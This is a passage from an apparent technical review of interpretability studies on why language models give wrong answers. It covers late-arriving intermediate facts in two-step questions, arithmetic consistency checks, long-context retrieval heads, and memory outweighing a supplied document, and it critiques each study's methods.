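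The researchers also tried to identify which of the three calls had caused a wrong answer. For 193 failures of the 8-billion-parameter model, they repeated the Read call, each time ablating a set of 30 features associated with Write, Manage or Read. They blamed the call whose features, when removed, lowered the probability of the model's answer most. They were correct in 76.2% of cases, compared with 73.1% for a language model that read a record of all the calls, a difference of about six failures. This small lead could be due to errors in the correct labels, which came partly from another language model that people agreed with 79% to 84% of the time.

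If the Write call fails to save a fact, that fact is already missing when the Read call begins. The ablation shows which features supported the wrong answer during Read, but not why those features should reveal a mistake made in an earlier call. Accuracy was also lower in the other two models tested, at 57.1% with 4 billion parameters and 70.4% with 14 billion.

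## Which failures occur because information arrives late or is not used?

A model can store every fact an answer requires and still answer incorrectly. For example, a wrong answer to the prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" can have several causes. The model may not store who performed the song, or it may store the facts but have no circuit for looking up one after the other. It may also have the facts and the circuit but fail to use the first fact where the second lookup needs it.

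A few extra questions can help separate these cases. A model that names John Lennon as the performer and Yoko Ono as his spouse has both facts. If it also answers other two-step questions, it can probably combine facts. If it still fails on the full question, it is probably not using the information it has.

Such a fault can occur because a component can read only what lower layers have written. Suppose "John Lennon" first appears in the residual stream at layer 20, but the MLP block that holds the fact about his spouse is in layer 15. The model then can't use that block to look up the spouse, at this position or any later one. Writing "John Lennon" into the text avoids this problem, because the model processes the new tokens from the bottom layer up.

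### Two-step questions

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for this fault in six Llama and Pythia models. They first discarded questions that a model could answer with "Imagine" or "the performer of" left out. Then they compared questions the models got right with those the models got wrong despite answering each step correctly on its own.

The researchers looked for the intermediate answer using Patchscopes, a method that copies a vector into a second prompt designed to make the model describe it. If the model continues that prompt with "John Lennon", they count the vector as containing him. At the position where "Imagine" ends, they could read out the performer in 41% to 78% of cases, mostly from early layers. The final answer typically appeared later, at the last position of the prompt.

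They suspected that in the failures, the intermediate answer came too late for the layers that could use it. To test this, they recorded a vector at one layer, ran the same prompt again and inserted the vector at the same position in an earlier layer. They call this back-patching. The table shows the average layer at which the intermediate answer first became readable, and the share of errors that back-patching repaired.

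| Model | Layer, right answers | Layer, wrong answers | Repaired at the end of "Imagine" | Repaired at the last position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 8.9 | 9.1 | 41% | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 7.7 | 7.4 | 32% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.9 | 11.9 | 39% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 27.1 | 29.2 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 5.4 | 4.9 | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 5.0 | 6.3 | 63% | 62% |

The repair rates of 32% to 66% are best-case figures, because an error counts as repaired if any pair of layers produces the right answer. A 32-layer model has 496 such pairs. If each pair independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing the right answer by accident, 39% of the errors would count as repaired. Chance is unlikely to explain all the repairs, since the successful patches weren't spread evenly. At the last position in Llama 2 13B, they mostly moved vectors from upper layers to lower ones. Inserting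 vectors from unrelated prompts would show how much of the effect is due to chance.

Accuracy stayed at 100% on questions the models had already answered correctly, because under the same rule one harmless pair among hundreds is enough. This result doesn't mean that a fixed patch would preserve correct answers. Biran and colleagues don't offer back-patching as a practical repair, and they expect written step-by-step reasoning to work far better.

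The layers in the table are mixed evidence for the timing explanation. In four of the six models, the intermediate answer appeared 0.2 to 3 layers later in the failures than in the successes. In the other two it appeared slightly earlier, and one of these, Pythia 6.9B, had the highest repair rate. Back-patching must therefore do more than make up for a late first step.

The researchers also blocked attention from the end of "Imagine" to the last position, seven layers at a time. Together with two other tests, this suggested that in most models information moved to the last position earlier in the failures than in the successes. In the failures, a head might therefore fetch the intermediate answer before it is ready. But the researchers counted blocking as having an effect on a right answer only if it made the answer wrong, while for a wrong answer they counted any change in the text. This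 looser criterion could by itself make the movement appear earlier in the failures.

In 33% to 65% of the failures, Patchscopes could read the correct final answer from the last position. The model may have computed the answer in these cases without using it, or the answer may have been computed only during the second prompt. Patchscopes inserts each vector at every layer of that prompt, including the early ones, so the additional layers may have produced the answer, as they do in back-patching.

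### A different explanation of the same repair

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, dispute that models take the steps in order. They applied Patchscopes to questions with two to four steps in GPT-J 6B and Llama 3 8B. On four-step questions in Llama 3, the final answer became readable at the last position at layer 4.2 on average, while the first intermediate answer became readable at the subject (the equivalent of "Imagine") only at layer 5.6. If the model took the steps in order, the intermediate answer would become readable first.

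Liu and colleagues argue in an appendix, without testing it, that early MLP blocks recall many related facts at once, including facts that belong to later steps. Attention heads in deeper layers then pick out the facts needed for the answer. On this account, the model fails when the early recall is too weak or the later selection misses the right fact. Back-patching would help because inserting a vector from a deep layer low in the model strengthens the early recall.

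The evidence that the final answer can appear in an earlier layer than the first intermediate answer depends on whether the layers are averaged or compared question by question. On average, the final answer came first only on Llama 3's four-step questions, and filtering out noisy readings cut its lead there from 1.4 layers to between 0.2 and 0.8. When the researchers compared the two layers question by question in Llama 3, the final answer came first in 37% of two-step questions, 46% of three-step questions and 70% of four-step questions. The paper's statement that two-step questions show no inversion therefore holds only for the averages.

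Some of these early answers could be accidental, because Patchscopes often produces a common country or city when the vector comes from a very early layer, and such a guess can match the right answer. Others could come from shortcuts, where the model has associated the subject directly with the final answer. This study used questions the model answered correctly both as a whole and step by step, which doesn't rule out shortcuts. Biran and colleagues had tried to remove questions that could be answered this way. The recall account can accommodate shortcuts as recall that goes straight to the answer, but they would be weak evidence of how a model combines facts when it has to.

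Liu and colleagues also tested whether early recall at the end of the prompt affects the answer. They replaced single activations with values from a run with noise added to the subject. In GPT-J, replacing early activations hurt the right answer more at the last few positions than at the subject. In Llama 3, the model with the clearest inversion, the effect was much weaker at the last positions than at the subject, so early recall seemed to matter less there than in GPT-J.

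Both accounts predict that back-patching will repair some errors, so more repairs of the same kind can't show which is right. One could instead remove the final answer's direction from the late vector before inserting it. If the model still answered correctly, the intermediate answer would have been enough, as the timing explanation requires. If it didn't, the original repair probably depended on traces of the final answer already in the vector.

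### Checking a sum before working it out

The evidence for bad timing is stronger in arithmetic. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) asked four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters to judge short solutions, such as "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples." Each faulty solution was paired with a correct version, and a model had to judge both correctly to get credit, so a model that rejected everything would score zero.

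When only the written sum was wrong, the models got between 61% and 99% of the pairs right. When the same wrong number appeared in both the sum and the sentence after it ("5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples."), they got only 3% to 41% right. Yet all four models completed the sums correctly every time when asked for the result, so they had both the facts and the circuit needed for addition.

The models seem to compare the two written numbers instead of checking the addition. The researchers found attention heads, which they called consistency heads, that attend strongly from one number to the other when their digits match. The activity of these heads can therefore be used to detect errors that make the two numbers differ, but not a wrong sum that the text repeats exactly.

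The researchers chose six of these heads from layers 12 and 13 of Qwen2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers. They ran the model on texts that repeated the wrong sum and replaced the heads' attention patterns with those from texts in which only the sum was wrong. The model then detected many more of the repeated errors, though the paper shows the size of the gain only in a chart.

The researchers multiplied the inserted attention weights by 3.1 as well as swapping them in, so a head's weights added up to 3.1 instead of 1, which never happens in normal operation. The six random heads they used for comparison came from layers 1 to 27, so the control doesn't match the depth of the consistency heads. The experiment shows that the consistency heads can influence the verdict, but not that the model had begun to check the sum, since the inserted patterns came from texts whose numbers visibly disagreed.

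The check takes place in the middle layers, while most of the calculation circuit is in higher layers. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, a linear probe could read the correct sum from the residual stream only in the higher layers. Phi-3 Mini was the only one of the four models whose sum was readable to a significant degree in the middle layers. It also caught 41% of repeated errors, while the others caught at most 12%. This fits the idea that the other models compute the sum too late for the check, although Phi-3 Mini is only one example.

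In a second, more direct test of the idea, the researchers took Qwen's vector from layer 22 at the first digit of the written sum and added it to layer 1 at the second digit. They report an improvement of "around 81%" in detecting repeated errors. They presumably mean percentage points, because a relative gain of 81% would raise the original 12% to only 22%.

The digits used in the study suggest why this works. Every sum lay between 10 and 19, so the first digit was always 1. After reading that 1, the upper layers prepare to predict the correct next digit, which is 3 for 5 + 8. Adding their vector at the position of the written 6 puts the computed digit and the written one in the same place before the consistency heads run. If this reading is right, the model already had a working check but computed the correct digit too late for the check to use it.

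This result is better evidence for a timing fault than the repair of two-step questions, because one fixed pair of layers worked across many prompts. Detection of errors that appeared only in the written sum did not fall much either. The gains were strong in the other three models but not in Llama 3.2 3B. The study covers only additions of two single-digit numbers in eight sentence patterns, where comparing one digit is enough to find any error.

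### A right value that loses to a wrong one

Sometimes a model outputs the wrong value even though the right one has reached the last vector. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) studied this in the preprint *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, using prompts that assign a word to each of two keys, such as "KEY1 = [apple]" and later "KEY2 = [banana]". Filler text separates the assignments from a question about the first key. To make the task harder, the researchers scattered the wrong word through the filler twelve times. With about 50 possible answers, guessing would succeed about 2% of the time.

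With 256 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5 3B answered about 20% of the questions correctly. In 74% of the trials where it chose a wrong word from the list, a linear probe on the final-layer vector recovered the right word. In another experiment, restating the correct assignment every 128 tokens raised the number of right answers at 1,024 tokens from 0 to 399 out of 400. The table combines results from several runs.

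| Tokens of filler | Right answers | Right word recovered by the probe on errors | Right answers with restatements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 99.9% | not reported | not reported |
| 256 | 20% | 74% | 97% |
| 512 | under 1% | 39% | 99% |
| 1,024 | 0% | not reported | 99.8% |

At 256 tokens, the right word's logit was on average only 1.0 below that of the strongest wrong word. This made the right word about 2.8 times less likely than its rival, but far more likely than a word the model had not used. The right assignment evidently influenced the output, though less than the repeated wrong word did, so Karim and colleagues overstate the case at this length when they describe the right word as encoded but not used.

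A probe can do better than the model because it is trained on labelled examples of this task. It can learn to discount whatever the repeated word adds to the vector, while the model's output matrix has to work for every kind of text. Timing may also contribute to these errors. At layer 18 of 36, the probe recovered the right word in only 8% of them, so the information seems to become readable at the last position fairly late.

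The two main results come from different distances, and the restatements don't show that the unaided model had the right word at 1,024 tokens. At that distance, the right word's logit trailed its rival's by 9.9, making the right word about 20,000 times less likely. Restating the assignment every 128 tokens also brings it back to a distance at which the model hardly ever failed, so the experiment shows that the model could do the task once the evidence was close. The researchers designed controls that restate something irrelevant or the wrong word, but they report results only for the correct restatements.

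The difficulty occurs only in some models and tasks. Gemma 2 2B, which is smaller than the Qwen model, answered 99.8% of these questions correctly at 1,024 tokens without help. When the task was to recall the first of several values assigned to the same key, restatements did not help Llama 3.2 3B at 2,048 tokens. Most of its answers were no longer words from the list, which looks more like a failure to carry out the task than a failure to use a value.

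The preprint also attributes corruption of the right answer to late MLP blocks, but its patching results suggest another explanation. In the instruction-tuned Qwen model, patching the last MLP block's output from successful runs into failing ones lowered the right word's lead over its rival by 3.3 logits. The block must therefore have reduced that lead more when the model succeeded than when it failed. It may have been suppressing the leading answer, as late MLP blocks normally did in the model that McGrath and colleagues studied.

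### Heads that fetch facts from a document

In ordinary documents, much of the fetching depends on a small share of attention heads. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, hid a sentence in a long, unrelated text and asked the model about it. They gave a head credit for a generated token if the token came from the hidden sentence and the head was attending to that token more than to any other. A head that earns credit for nine tokens of a ten-token sentence scores 0.9. In each model they tested, only 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1, and they named these retrieval heads.

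Masking the top 50 retrieval heads, about 5% of all heads, pushed every model's score on the hidden-sentence test below 50, while masking random heads had a much smaller effect. In Mistral 7B, masking retrieval heads also lowered the F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, on questions about recent news articles by 9.2% and 23.1% in the two cases reported. It hardly affected performance on questions that the model answered directly from memory. As a group, retrieval heads pass the tests of necessity and specificity, with random heads as a control. Masking them creates a missing computation, since the fact is still in the document but the model can no longer retrieve it.

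It is harder to say whether this also explains natural errors. Wu and colleagues report that retrieval heads are inactive when an unmodified model invents an answer, but this is partly true by definition. A head's score increases only when the generated token comes from the hidden sentence, so every head scores low on an invented answer. Their more informative finding is that the heads mostly attended to the first token, the attention sink, during invented answers. In other errors, the heads were active but attended to the wrong passage.

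*Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the set of active heads also changes from one token to the next. In Llama 3.1 8B, an average of 13 heads were retrieving at each step, but 238 of the 1,024 did so at least once. Masking the heads active at each step nearly eliminated correct answers on the hidden-sentence test. Masking a similar number from a fixed list of the strongest retrieval heads reduced accuracy much less.

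The comparison gives the changing set of heads an advantage. At each step, the researchers let the model choose its next token, then disabled exactly the heads pointing to that token and reran the step. A fixed list can't be adjusted to each token. The two sets also matched in size only on average, so at steps where many heads were retrieving, the researchers disabled fewer with the fixed list.

Lin and colleagues also claim that even a longer fixed list misses most of the active heads, but their measurements for Llama 3.1 8B imply that a list of 100 contains nearly all of them. They measure overlap by dividing the number of heads that are both active and on the list by the number that are either. This value is 0.35 for the top 20 heads on the list and 0.124 for the top 100. If 13 heads are active, the value for a list of 100 can't exceed 0.13, even when every active head is on it. A value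 of 0.124 therefore means that on average at least 12 of the 13 were on the list. The active heads change from token to token, but nearly always within the same hundred. Someone investigating a wrong answer could start with that list and check which of its heads were active when the first wrong token appeared.

### When memory outweighs the document

A model given the right passage can still answer wrongly, because its own memory of the subject also influences the answer. In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the influence of the passage from that of the model's memory, which the attribution graphs of retrieval failures had not done. They used Llama 2 7B answers that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by an accurate document.

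Their document score applies to one attention head at a time. It takes the 10% of document tokens to which the head attends most, averages their final-layer vectors and measures how similar the result is to the vector of the token being generated. The memory score applies to an MLP block. It uses the logit lens to turn the residual stream before and after the block into two probability distributions over the vocabulary, $q_{\text{before}}$ and $q_{\text{after}}$, and measures the distance between them:

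$$\text{memory score} = \text{JSD}(q_{\text{before}} \,\|\, q_{\text{after}})$$

JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they move apart.

In unsupported answers, 1,006 of the 1,024 heads had lower document scores on average, and MLP blocks in the later layers had higher memory scores. The heads with the largest differences tended to be ones whose weights are suited to copying tokens (correlation 0.41). Sun and colleagues conclude that unsupported answers arise when late MLP blocks add too much from memory and the document's information doesn't reach the answer. They found that the copying heads had usually attended to the right information and the model lost it afterwards, which would make most of these errors failures to use information.

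The names of both scores are somewhat misleading. The memory score measures only how much an MLP block changes the prediction. If a block raises the probability of "Lyon" from 50% to 90% and lowers that of "Paris" from 50% to 10%, the score is 0.15 bits whether "Lyon" came from the model's memory or from the document. A low document score means that the generated text doesn't resemble the passages the model attended to, which is close to what "unsupported" means. So it is not very surprising that the difference appeared in 98% of the heads, whether they copy or not.

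The researchers also intervened on supported answers, by adding noise to the attention of copying heads and by amplifying the late MLP blocks. Both changes affected the probability of these answers more than the same changes to other heads and blocks did. Supported answers thus depend on the copying heads, but this doesn't show that weak copying caused the unsupported ones. Testing that requires strengthening the heads in answers that would otherwise fail. Sun and colleagues built a repair that increases the contribution of copying heads and reduces that of late MLP blocks, and they report that it made Llama models more truthful. Because the repair makes both changes at once, this result doesn't show whether the document's information had been too weak or the model's memory too strong. Applying each change separately to the same failed answers would help to distinguish the two.
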